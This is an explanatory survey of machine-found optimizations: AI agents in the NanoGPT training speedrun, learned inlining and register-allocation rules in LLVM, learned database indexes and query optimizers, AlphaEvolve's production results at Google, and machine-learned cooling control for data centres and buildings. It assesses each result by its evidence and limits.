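Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting recipe and the 2,600-step claim, while Opus 5 closed 54%. But Fable 5 ran three times as long. After 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, and two runs of the same model typically differ by about 54 steps at that point. The company usually launched at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one, so the final figures reflect some good luck. They are enough to distinguish the strongest models from the weakest, but not Fable 5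 from Opus 5.

Nearly all the models tried similar ideas, such as limiting the size of weights and updates, averaging the weights near the end of training, and keeping the step size high for longer. They differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or took a crash in their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful normalization step because of its own scaling errors. Stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Opus 5 set a record this way by retuning an optimizer setting. Kimi K3 removed two earlier improvements that had stopped helping, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

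In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents also measured the noise in their results themselves, and the estimate in their instructions turned out to be slightly too high. In 42 runs, they discovered that even two training runs with the same seed end with different losses, because GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can reveal smaller differences without extra compute.

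Some agents built small simulations to avoid expensive training runs. Kimi K3 used one to improve the formula behind Muon's matrix step, which is meant to bring all the patterns in an update to equal strength. The standard formula left their strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, and the new one left them between 0.98 and 1.00. But in training, the new formula's loss was 0.002 higher. A gap that small could be due to chance if the two runs used different seeds, but the agent had no reason to adopt the new formula based on this result.

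None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest, where combining and tuning known techniques is often enough to make progress. Cutting off the internet doesn't remove what a model learned in training, but access to other entries may have mattered. GPT-5.5 beat the human record of 2,990 steps in May, but its best result in August was 3,234. The comparison is rough, because the two agents in May used about 14,000 GPU-hours between them, while GPT-5.5's best run in August used roughly 200.

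Human and machine records are also becoming harder to tell apart. Opus 4.7's recipe held the record in May, so the later claim of 2,600 steps may build on it, even though Prime Intellect counts that claim as human. It is unclear who has held the record on either track since August.

### From small contests to large training runs

Muon is the strongest evidence that speedruns can help large models, since developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But Muon is one of 77 records, and a person invented it. METR cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest gains in training efficiency come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. A contest at a single model size can't distinguish those ideas from ones whose benefits shrink as models grow.

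Some records depend on the contest's hardware or model size. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, changing the number of small adjustable factors in the model from 64 to 56 or 72 made training noticeably faster, probably because of how the GPUs read memory. Another entry removed part of the first layer and trained for more steps to compensate, a trade that may not be worthwhile in a different model.

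Other changes address a problem that is smaller in large runs. Each training step in the speedrun uses 262,144 tokens, and a single document can have up to 70,000, so one long document could supply more than a quarter of a step's text. The contributor limited each document to 2,048 tokens, so every step draws on at least 128 documents. In a large run with 4 million tokens per step, the same long document would make up less than 2% of the text even without a limit. Keeping the start of each document in view may still help at that size, but the benefit from variety should be much smaller.

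Prime Intellect doesn't strongly expect the methods from its trial to work in large models. It suggests speedruns with larger models, which would test this directly but require far more computing power.

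## Learned rules in compilers and databases, tested and in use

Most machine-found training recipes have not yet been used outside the contests that produced them. Companies have put learned rules into both compilers and databases, so there is more evidence of how these rules work in practice. Compilers and databases make many small decisions whose best answers would take far too long to compute, so they rely on heuristics that engineers have tuned by hand.

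### Two decisions in a compiler

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code. Suppose a function takes 40 bytes and each call to it takes 10. If the program calls it once, inlining shrinks the total from 50 bytes to 40, because the compiler can delete the original. If the program calls it three times, inlining every call raises the total from 70 bytes to 120. But one of those calls may pass a constant that lets the compiler shrink that call's copy to 6 bytes, and inlining only that call saves 4 bytes.

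Inlining also affects speed. It saves the time taken by the call itself, but the longer code may not fit in the processor's cache. Each decision changes the code that later decisions depend on, and 30 calls allow more than a billion combinations of choices. LLVM therefore estimates how large the copy will be after simplification and inlines the call if the estimate is below a threshold. Over the years, engineers have added many adjustments, such as different thresholds for calls that run often.

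In register allocation, the compiler chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers. A function often needs more values at once than there are registers, so some have to be kept in memory, which takes longer to access. The delay matters most for values used often, such as those in a loop that runs a million times. LLVM puts the values in a queue and uses a priority rule to choose which ones get a register first.

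### MLGO, a neural network inside LLVM

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google replaced LLVM's inlining rule with a small neural network for programs that need to be small. The network uses 11 numbers to decide whether to inline a function call. These include the number of code blocks in the calling and called functions, the number of constant arguments and an estimate of the call's cost. The rest of the compiler is unchanged, so a bad decision can make a program larger or slower but not incorrect.

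Nobody knows the right answer for each call, so the network has to learn by trial and error. One method, policy gradient, is a form of reinforcement learning. The network gives each call a probability of inlining, the compiler processes a file accordingly, and training changes the network's weights θ by

θ ← θ + α · (R − B) · Σ ∇ log π,

where α is the step size, π is the probability the network gave to each decision it made, R is the number of bytes saved and B is the number that LLVM's own rule saves on the same file. If R is 1,200 and B is 1,000, every decision in the file becomes more likely, including any bad ones. Only over many files do the good decisions stand out. To save time, the network first learns to imitate LLVM's rule. The team used PPO, a refinement of this method.

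The other method, evolution strategies, randomly changes the network's weights and learns from the results, as VeLO's outer training did. It needs only the final sizes, not a record of each decision, but takes far more computation.

| Method | Reduction in code size | Parallel workers | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 4.95% | 100 | 12 hours |
| Evolution strategies, same network | 3.74% | 488 | 60 hours |
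| Evolution strategies, deeper network | 5.94% | 488 | 150 hours |

The baseline is LLVM's own setting for the smallest code, and the test program is the Google search application that also supplied the training files. The best network used about 61 times as much worker time as the first and reduced code size by one more percentage point. All three networks also shrank programs they had not trained on, by up to 7% according to Trofin and colleagues. The networks still reduced code size four months later, after both the programs and the compiler had changed, though sometimes by less. The network adds about 1% to compile time.

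Trofin and colleagues chose code size because a computer can measure it exactly, and they report no gains in speed. In the *Magellan* slides (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), Google engineers list both inlining and register allocation as successful uses of MLGO. They add that neural networks are hard to use when inlining for speed, because data-centre performance is hard to turn into a reward.

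### AlphaEvolve writes the rule as code

The slides describe a different approach, in which AlphaEvolve writes the inlining rule in C++. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. The search starts from a rule that never inlines. For each new version, the system rebuilds the compiler, compiles a whole program with it and measures the result.

When AlphaEvolve could only combine 38 ready-made inputs, its best rule made Google's search application 4.27% smaller than LLVM's standard heuristic did. When it could use any information in the compiler, progress was slower at first, but the reduction reached 5.23% after a day and a half. The rule has 143 lines of code, while LLVM's hand-written one has 2,115. But LLVM's rule also has to produce fast programs, and Chen and colleagues warn that a rule with both goals might not be as short.

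The system worked better when the language model wrote a template with named settings and left their values to a separate program, which tried ten combinations at a time. This avoided recompiling the compiler for each combination, and the share of invalid candidates fell from over 65% to 13%. The search then exceeded a 5% reduction in about five hours.

Speed was harder to improve. The slides report a search for a rule that would make clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, run faster. It started 33% behind LLVM's own rule and finished 0.2% behind. Most of that gain came from inlining at all, since the starting rule did none. The paper reports different runs. One with Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck 2.4% behind after 60 rounds, and one with the newer Gemini 3 Pro failed to get ahead in 100 rounds, which took about a week. A run in which Gemini 3 Pro continued from the older model's best rule finished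 0.61% ahead.

That lead is small given that the search picks the best of many noisy timings, and the main text reports no test of this rule on other programs. But the comparison is demanding, because both versions of clang already used optimization across files and profiles of which code runs most often. Earlier speed gains from neural networks in LLVM came from small benchmarks that used neither.

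For register allocation, the search found that giving every value the same priority was almost as good as LLVM's elaborate rule. A large search workload ran only 0.15% slower. The team also tried two problems in XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning. One search beat hand-written rules by 7% according to a cost model, and the other would have placed fourth among 20 teams in a contest. According to the slides, neither result had been tested in the full compiler.

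It is unclear how much computing this approach needs compared with training a network. Chen and colleagues state in the slides that AlphaEvolve seems to need many more samples, but that a few hundred are enough to come close to the best known results. The samples may not be equivalent, because one AlphaEvolve sample involves a whole program, while MLGO's training compiled individual files.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had provided insights for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by "nearly 9%". The announcement does not identify the programs or the baseline. The figure is close to a result in the *Magellan* paper, where the evolved rule shrank more than ten production programs by 8.79% on average. Google's existing neural network shrank the same programs by 8.52%. If this is the source of the claim, switching from the network to the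 new rule would make a typical program only about 0.3% smaller.

### Indexes that predict where a record is

An index lets a database find a record without reading the whole table. The usual kind, a B-tree, is a tree of pages, and a search follows pointers from one page to the next until it reaches the record. If each page has 100 entries, a search can find one record among 100 million by reading four pages.

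In *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (2017), Kraska, Beutel and colleagues proposed predicting a key's position instead. For example, a table might hold the sorted keys 12, 19, 23, 41, 48, 67, 71, 77, 94 and 99. A simple model predicts a key's position by dividing the key by 10 and rounding to the nearest whole number. For 67 it predicts position 7, which holds 71. Since 71 is too large, the search steps back and finds 67 at position 6. The model is never off by more than one position for these ten keys. A search for 70 also starts at position 7. Because 71 is too large and the key before it, 67, is too small, 70 isn't in the table.

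With 100 million records, a model that is never off by more than 500 places leaves about 1,000 positions to check. Repeatedly halving that range finds the record in about 10 steps, compared with 27 for the whole table. One model is rarely that accurate on real data, so Kraska and colleagues used several levels of models. The first model might narrow 100 million positions to 10,000 and select a second model, which narrows them to about 100. They reported lookups up to 70% faster than a well-optimized B-tree, using about a tenth of the memory.

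These results are for data that doesn't change. Adding the key 15 to the example moves every later key one place. The model still predicts position 2 for 23, which is now at position 4, so its largest error has doubled. Two designs from 2020 handle insertions. ALEX leaves gaps between keys so that adding one moves few others, and it retrains or splits parts of the index as they fill up. The PGM-index covers the keys with straight-line segments, each with a guaranteed maximum error, and collects new keys in smaller indexes that it merges from time to time.

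The early results met with doubt because researchers had spent decades improving B-trees. Kipf, Marcus and colleagues (2019), in *SOSD*, built a benchmark with real data to settle the question and found that learned indexes often outperformed conventional ones. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes*, then compared three carefully tuned learned indexes with several conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned indexes could again be faster, but the comparison covered only unchanging data in one continuous block of memory. Kraska also co-wrote both benchmark papers, so they are not independent confirmation.

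### How a database orders joins

Many database queries combine, or join, several tables. Suppose a film database has 100,000 films, 1 million roles and 50,000 actors, and someone asks for all actors in films from 1950. There are 1,000 such films, with ten roles each. The database can match those films with their roles first, which gives 10,000 rows, and then look up the actors. If it starts by matching every role with its actor, it produces 1 million rows and then discards nearly all of them. A query on ten tables has up to 3.6 million possible join orders, and the database also has to choose a method for each join.

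The query optimizer makes these choices by estimating how many rows each step will produce. Its estimates can be far off when the properties a query asks for are related. Suppose that in a database of 100,000 films, 1 in 100 is Japanese and 1 in 100 has Japanese dialogue. An optimizer that treats these properties as independent estimates that ten films have both, when the true number is probably close to 1,000. When its estimate is low, the optimizer tends to choose a loop join, which handles rows one at a time and becomes slow when there are many.

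*Neo* (2019) presents what it calls the first fully learned query optimizer. A neural network predicts how long a query plan will take to run, and a search uses the predictions to build the plan step by step. *Bao* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2020) reports that Neo needs about 24 hours of training and can't handle changes to the data or table structure.

Bao leaves planning to the existing optimizer and only gives it hints, such as "don't use loop joins". That hint makes one query in a standard test about three times as fast and another almost 50 times as slow, so Bao has to choose for each query:

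1. The existing optimizer makes a plan under each of 48 sets of hints.
2. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
3. Bao runs the plan with the best prediction and records the actual time.
4. After every 100 queries, it retrains the network on up to 2,000 recent ones. The training includes some randomness, so Bao sometimes tries plans it knows little about.

On 5,000 film queries, Bao cut the total time on the open-source database PostgreSQL from over six hours to just over three. The cloud bill fell from $4.60 to $2.20, including the GPU for training. On a commercial database, the saving was only about 20%. Much of the gain came from the slowest queries. On one type of machine, 99% of queries finished in under 20 seconds with Bao, compared with 130 seconds without it.

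### Retests of learned optimizers

*Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2023) tested five learned optimizers against PostgreSQL. Its main test has 113 queries built from 33 templates. Queries from one template join the same tables but filter them differently, so a system trained on some of them may only need to remember a good join order for the others. The study therefore split the queries into training and test sets in three ways. The easiest holds back one query per template for testing, the next divides the queries at random, and the hardest holds back whole templates.

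PostgreSQL did best in almost all the experiments. Even with the easiest division, Bao matched PostgreSQL's execution time of about 30 seconds but spent 8.5 seconds longer choosing plans. Neo took 93 seconds. LEON, a newer system, took 9.6 hours to choose its plans. HybridQO, which combines hints with its own predictions, did best of the five and beat PostgreSQL on a few divisions. Systems with longer training generally did worse.

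These results don't necessarily contradict Bao's. Bao had learned from a continuous stream of thousands of queries with recurring templates, while Lehmann and colleagues gave it only 80 to 90 training queries. They also gave PostgreSQL a stronger setup, with 4 gigabytes of working memory instead of the default 4 megabytes used in Bao's tests. Bao may well help a company that runs similar queries all day, but the tests suggest that it adds little to a well-tuned database with few past queries to learn from.

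Lehmann and colleagues also trained Bao on a database with half the films removed and then tested it on the full one. One query took 8.4 seconds, 24 times as long as the 0.35 seconds it took with a version trained on the full data. Some queries became faster, but users are unlikely to care about the average if a familiar report becomes that much slower.

Later work has had mixed results. *GenJoin* (2024) reports that two earlier systems performed differently under fair testing than in their own papers. The developers of one system withheld their training code because retraining couldn't reproduce the published results. GenJoin took 104 seconds on the easiest division, compared with 154 for PostgreSQL, but a chart of these results omits planning time. *RELOAD* (2026) reports speedups over PostgreSQL of 1.55 and 1.18 times on two benchmarks. On a third, it only matched PostgreSQL, and the other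 learned systems did worse.

### What runs in production

The table lists what is known about the use of these systems.

| System | What it decides | Use |
|---|---|---|
| MLGO | Inlining for small code | Chrome on phones, Google's Fuchsia operating system and its Android search app, as of October 2025 |
| AlphaEvolve's inlining rule | The same | Production-ready according to its developers, who name no product that uses it |
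| QO-Advisor | Hints for query plans | Microsoft's data-processing system SCOPE in 2022, later use unclear |
| CE Feedback | Assumptions behind row estimates | Microsoft SQL Server |
| History-based optimizations | Query plans, based on earlier runs | Google BigQuery |

The database systems in the table are more cautious than Neo or Bao. CE Feedback compares the estimated number of rows with the actual number. In the example of Japanese films, if the optimizer expected ten rows and got 1,000, CE Feedback could switch to assuming that the two facts are related. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (2022) describes how Microsoft researchers extended Bao's idea while limiting slowdowns. According to *HERO* (2024), QO-Advisor changes only one hint at a time and tests the new plan against the old one.

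It is unclear whether any major database uses learned indexes by default. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (2020) applies them to data on disk, but its publication doesn't mean that Google adopted them. Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with finding better storage rules for the database Spanner, as the next section describes.

Companies are still reluctant to use learned query optimizers, according to *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025). It cites the resources needed for training and prediction, and workloads that drift away from the training data. *HERO* adds that Bao's predictions are unreliable and hard to interpret, so it is difficult to find out why a query has become slow. Marcus and colleagues argue that engineers can at least see which hint Bao chose and ban it.

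MLGO avoids most of these problems because it works in a compiler. The compiler runs before the program reaches its users, so engineers can measure the finished program and reject it if it is too large. If the network handles one file badly, they can go back to the old rule for that file. A bad inlining decision usually adds some bytes to the program, while a bad join order can make someone wait minutes instead of seconds. Program code also seems to change more slowly than the contents of a database in the ways that matter to the rule. Google's current inlining network was about two years old when *Magellan* tested it, and it still worked well.

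### Neural networks and readable code

In the inlining tests, code written by a language model produced slightly smaller programs than a neural network did. But AlphaEvolve had worked with recent versions of the compiler and the search application, while nobody had retrained the network. There is no good evidence yet that either approach finds better rules.

A rule written as code is easier to ship than a neural network. Building LLVM with MLGO's neural network requires parts of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, so MLGO is optional and most LLVM users still get the hand-written rule. An evolved rule is code that LLVM's maintainers can review, as they did AlphaDev's sorting routines.

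Engineers can also learn from a rule written as code. LLVM's rule inlines less when the goal is a small program. The evolved rule instead inlines aggressively when a function has only one caller or changes nothing outside itself, because the compiler can then often delete more code than it copied. Trofin and colleagues deliberately gave up this kind of understanding because they expected a neural network to use more information than people could manage in code.

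Even readable code can be risky to repair. The evolved rule still contains weights and thresholds that a program tuned, and changing one to fix a single application could make others larger. With MLGO, engineers would add the problem application to the training files and retrain on all of them. Trofin and colleagues had little experience with such repairs when they wrote their paper, so it is hard to say which method takes less work over several years.

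Language models have also begun to write rules for databases. In *AI-Driven Research for Databases* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 evolved a policy for rewriting queries into equivalent ones that run faster. On two benchmarks, the rewritten queries ran on average 2.6 and 4.0 times as fast as those from R-Bot, which uses a language model to rewrite each query. But each query template supplied one training query and one test query, which differed only in their values. Lehmann and colleagues consider this kind of split the easiest, so the policy may do less well on queries with a new structure.

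## Production results in data-centre scheduling, chip design, model training and cooling

Google also uses AlphaEvolve's code outside its compilers. The best-documented example is a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which runs in all of the company's data centres.

### Stranded resources in Borg

Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines. Suppose a machine has 16 processor cores and 64 GB of memory, and Borg gives it four jobs that each need 2 cores and 16 GB. The memory is now full, so the machine can't take another job, and its other 8 cores are stranded. Two of those jobs and two that each need 6 cores and 16 GB would have used all the cores and memory.

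This is a harder version of the bin packing in the first section, because each item has two sizes. When a job arrives, Borg finds the machines that can run it, and a heuristic scores each one. AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic then in use and arrived at this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free cores that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favors machines with high scores, although it also considers other goals.

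The last two terms add up to 2 when c = m and to more otherwise, so they favor machines where the job would leave free cores and memory in the same proportion as before. The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. The table shows the scores of three machines for a job that needs 4 cores and 8 GB of memory.

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
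| A | 5 cores, 40 GB | 0.80 | 0.20 | −5.25 | 1 core, 32 GB |
| B | 8 cores, 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 | 4 cores, 8 GB |
| C | 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 | 12 cores, 24 GB |

Machine A scores worst because it would have 32 GB left but only one core. B and C would both stay balanced. The rule ranks C above B because C has more room, whereas best fit would rank B above C.

The team scored candidate heuristics in a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's jobs and machines, then tested the best one on recent data that the search had not used. It beat the existing heuristic, so Google deployed it across its data centres. Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the new heuristic recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

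Google DeepMind reports that the rule also outperformed one from deep reinforcement learning and is easier for engineers to read and debug. Mistakes in the rule do limited harm, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

The paper doesn't explain how Google measured the 0.7%. Google's mix of jobs changes over time, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, a change with another cause could look like an effect of the rule. The agreement with the simulator makes this error less likely. Outsiders can read the formula but can't repeat the test without Google's data. A rule tailored to Google's jobs may also do worse elsewhere.

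### Faster kernels and a simpler circuit

AlphaEvolve also worked on a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models on TPUs. The kernel divides matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip and the surrounding operations. Engineers can test many tile sizes for each shape, but they have to repeat the tests whenever a shape changes. Alternatively, they can write one rule for all shapes, but this is hard to do well.

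AlphaEvolve searched for such a rule and timed each candidate on real TPUs. The team collected shapes from people who used the kernel, used half in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

Google DeepMind doesn't give the kernel's share of the training time, but Amdahl's law provides an estimate. If the kernel takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is f · (1 − 1/s). With s = 1.23,

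f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01 / 0.187,

which is about 5%. If "23%" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is 0.01/0.23, or about 4%. Rounding adds more uncertainty than the wording does. A true saving between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

A 1% saving takes almost 22 hours off a 90-day training run. The search also saved engineers' time, though Google DeepMind's accounts differ on how much. The paper compares days of automated experiments with several months of engineering, while the public announcement compares them with weeks.

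In another experiment, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-optimized code for FlashAttention, the attention kernel described earlier. The code was for one configuration of a model that serves users on GPUs. The kernel became 32% faster according to the paper, or up to 32.5% according to the announcement. The steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster. The system tested every edit on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google DeepMind doesn't say whether it put this kernel into use.

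AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a TPU circuit design for matrix multiplication to remove unneeded bits. TPU designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming chip. But the software that turns such designs into physical circuits independently made the same saving, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve. The AlphaEvolve paper gives no figures for the area or power saved.

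### Claims from 2026

In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that it now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of chips. It is unclear whether this is the same circuit as in the 2025 paper, which described the circuit change as a simple rewrite.

In the same announcement, Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Google's database Spanner by 20%. Spanner first writes new data to small files and later merges them into larger ones, so it writes the same data several times. If it writes 10 GB to storage for every 1 GB that users save, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% reduction brings it to 8. Merging less often reduces writing, but it can slow reading because the database has to look in more files. Google DeepMind doesn't report what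 happened to reading speed.

The announcement also reports that AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, a type of fast memory, when it is full. AlphaEvolve took two days to get a result that had previously taken people months. The announcement doesn't mention how much better the rules are or whether Google uses them.

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but needs 100 to 100,000 times as much computation and memory as computing on unencrypted data. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that started from two existing libraries, Jaxite and CROSS, and ran on 100 TPUs for up to a day. The time for one important operation fell from 10 milliseconds to 4, and two others became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast.

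The largest gain came from deleting an unnecessary conversion between number formats, since the numbers ranged only from 0 to 255 and already fit in the existing format. The deletion cut the time for the main step from about 6.3 milliseconds to about 3.5. It is a useful correction to the baseline rather than a new algorithm, and Gorantala and colleagues had directed the search toward such changes. They have no automatic way to prove that the old and new code are equivalent, so a person reviews the best program before it goes into the library.

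Google has also sold access to AlphaEvolve since December 2025, starting with a private preview announced in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). The service became generally available on 9 July 2026. Customers can run the evaluator on their own computers.

*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects statements from AlphaEvolve customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a large training pipeline after the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic found warehouse routes that were 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 kilometers of staff travel. The retailer Coolblue cut the error of its demand forecasts by over 5% in 200 rounds. Other statements are vaguer. The chip maker Infineon calls its first experiments "very positive", and Oak Ridge National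 Laboratory describes running AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer but gives no speedup.

The table lists the evidence for the main claims.

| Result | Reported gain | Compared with | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borg rule | 0.7% of resources recovered | Google's earlier rule | Paper |
| Gemini kernel | 23% faster | Experts' rule | Paper |
| FlashAttention kernel | 32% faster | Compiler's optimized code | Paper |
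| First TPU circuit | No figure | Designers' earlier circuit | Paper |
| Encryption kernels | 1.18 to 2.5 times as fast | Jaxite and CROSS | Paper |
| Spanner | 20% less write amplification | Spanner's earlier rules | Announcement |
| Cache rules | Days instead of months | Earlier human effort | Announcement |
| Klarna's training | Twice the speed | Klarna's earlier pipeline | Customer's statement |
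| FM Logistic's routes | 10.4% more efficient | An already optimized method | Customer's statement |

Google staff wrote or co-wrote the papers that reported five of the results, and no independent test of any of the nine gains is known. The encryption results would be the easiest to check because they include the names of the libraries and the chip, and the exact times. Klarna and FM Logistic are outside companies, but their statements appear in Google's marketing for the product.

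### Equal effort and unreported failures

Production use provides evidence that a benchmark can't. Google has kept using the Borg scheduling rule, which has to handle whatever jobs people submit and work alongside all of Google's other software.

None of these records compares AlphaEvolve with engineers who had the same evaluator, computing budget and time. The closest comparison is from the advertising company WPP, where manual improvements raised prediction accuracy by about 1%, compared with 5–10% for AlphaEvolve. But WPP doesn't report how much time or computing each approach received. At Coolblue, the gain came from better input data and from combining several forecasting models. Data scientists often do both, so some of the gain may have come from trying more combinations. Simple searches would be another useful comparison, since those tested by Gideoni and colleagues did as well as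 an evolutionary system on several mathematical problems.

Companies also rarely report failures. For matrix multiplication, Google DeepMind listed all 54 sizes it had tried, including the two where AlphaEvolve did worse than the record. Its accounts of infrastructure work don't list every attempt, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve succeeded. Five successes in six attempts would suggest a much more dependable tool than five in 500.

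Software developers have had mixed reactions. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who said developers split into two camps after Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, used the approach on it. Some thought it would never work for them, and others had seen months of their work done in an hour. The commenter thought both camps were right. Another commenter wondered how well it would work on messy real-world code. At the software company JetBrains, engineers still choose the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it.

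### How much energy cooling takes

Machine-learned control of cooling has been used in production for longer than AlphaEvolve. Operators measure a data centre's efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the site uses divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.12 means that for every 100 units of energy the computers use, the site uses another 12 on overhead, which includes cooling and electrical losses.

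Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe a system trained on temperatures, power, pump speeds and other data from thousands of sensors. One group of neural networks predicted future power usage effectiveness (PUE). Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending settings that would break operating limits. In a test at one working data centre, the system reduced cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead by 15%.

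These two figures imply that cooling made up 0.15/0.40, or about 38%, of the overhead. In the example with 12 units of overhead, cooling would take 4.5 units and the system would save 1.8 of them, or 1.6% of the site's total energy. The saving would be much larger at a less efficient site. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that cooling takes 30–40% of the energy in a typical data centre. At that share, a 40% cut in cooling energy would save 12–16% of the total.

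Some press coverage confused the overhead with the PUE itself. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, for example, reports a 15% reduction in overall PUE. That would lower the example site's PUE from 1.12 to 0.95, which is impossible because a site can't use less total energy than its computers do.

The published evidence for the 40% figure is limited. Evans and Gao show a graph of one typical day, with the system switched on and then off. They promised a publication with more detail, but six years later, DeepMind researchers still cited a company blog post for the data-centre system.

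### From advice to direct control

At first, the system only made recommendations, and managers decided whether to follow them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). In 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a new version controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read the sensors, predicted how much energy different combinations of settings would use, and chose the most efficient one within its safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the choice, as ITWeb reports. Human operators continued to supervise the system.

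The new system's improvement rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, according to MacSurfer. Google expected further gains as the system collected more data. But more data may not explain the whole increase, because the weather also changes over nine months and Google's baseline is unclear.

Researchers disagree about whether the system in Google's data centres counts as reinforcement learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, a DeepMind paper discussed below, describes its own algorithm as similar to that system's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be ordinary predictive control. The energy savings are the same either way, but the classification matters to anyone citing them as a success for reinforcement learning.

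### Trials on alternating days

The most careful trials took place in ordinary buildings. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. It controlled the chiller plant, which cools the water that carries heat out of the buildings. It used 50 sensor readings and could change 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines were on. Every five minutes, it did the following:

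1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed limits.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination, along with 24 other quantities that had to stay within limits.
3. It discarded combinations that might break a limit, with a safety margin that grew when the networks disagreed.
4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally, it explored an uncertain one to learn more.

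Suppose the water must stay below 45°F, the networks predict 44°F on average, and the margin is twice their standard deviation. The controller accepts the combination if the standard deviation is 0.3°F, since the prediction plus the margin is 44.6°F, but rejects it if the standard deviation is 0.8°F, which brings the total to 45.6°F. When no combination was safe, the building's usual controller took over.

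Training was difficult because the usual controller had rarely changed some of its settings. The networks could predict energy use well from the weather and the building's demand alone, so their predictions often didn't depend on the settings, which were the only thing the new controller could change. Luo and colleagues found this problem by comparing the predicted effect of each setting with what cooling engineers expected. They then selected inputs separately for different predictions and favored data from days when the new controller had been running.

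At each site, the new controller and the usual one alternated daily for three months. The team excluded data from the first two hours after each switch, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The new controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex, and stayed within its limits about as often as the usual one.

This design rules out many explanations other than the controller, such as a cool month or a half-empty building. Engineers had also tuned the usual controller before the trials, which made the baseline strong. But the trials took place in months between the cold and warm seasons, and the savings were smaller on hot days with high demand, when the equipment ran near its maximum and left fewer options. The average savings over a full year might therefore be different. The team also changed the software during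 the trials, so the results don't show which parts of the system mattered.

One of the controller's methods was to run the cooling towers harder. The towers used more energy but produced colder water, which reduced the chillers' energy use by more than the towers' increase.

Meta instead trains a controller for its data centres in a simulator. This lets the controller try bad settings without overheating real servers, but the simulator has to be accurate. Meta (2022) checked the simulator against records from 24 random days in 2021, and the simulator's predictions of the supply air temperature were off by 1.3°F on average.

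The table compares the reported savings.

| System | Where | What fell | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | One data centre | Cooling energy | 40% |
| Luo and colleagues | University | Chiller plant energy | 9% |
| Luo and colleagues | Mixed-use complex | Chiller plant energy | 13% |
| Meta | One pilot site | Energy for supply fans | 20% |
| Meta | One pilot site | Water use | 4% |

The 40% and 9–13% figures come from different sites, equipment and baselines, so they don't contradict each other. Demand is fairly steady in Google's data centres, for example, but changes with occupancy in a commercial building. The lower figures are a better guide to how much such a controller can improve a well-tuned cooling system in an ordinary building.

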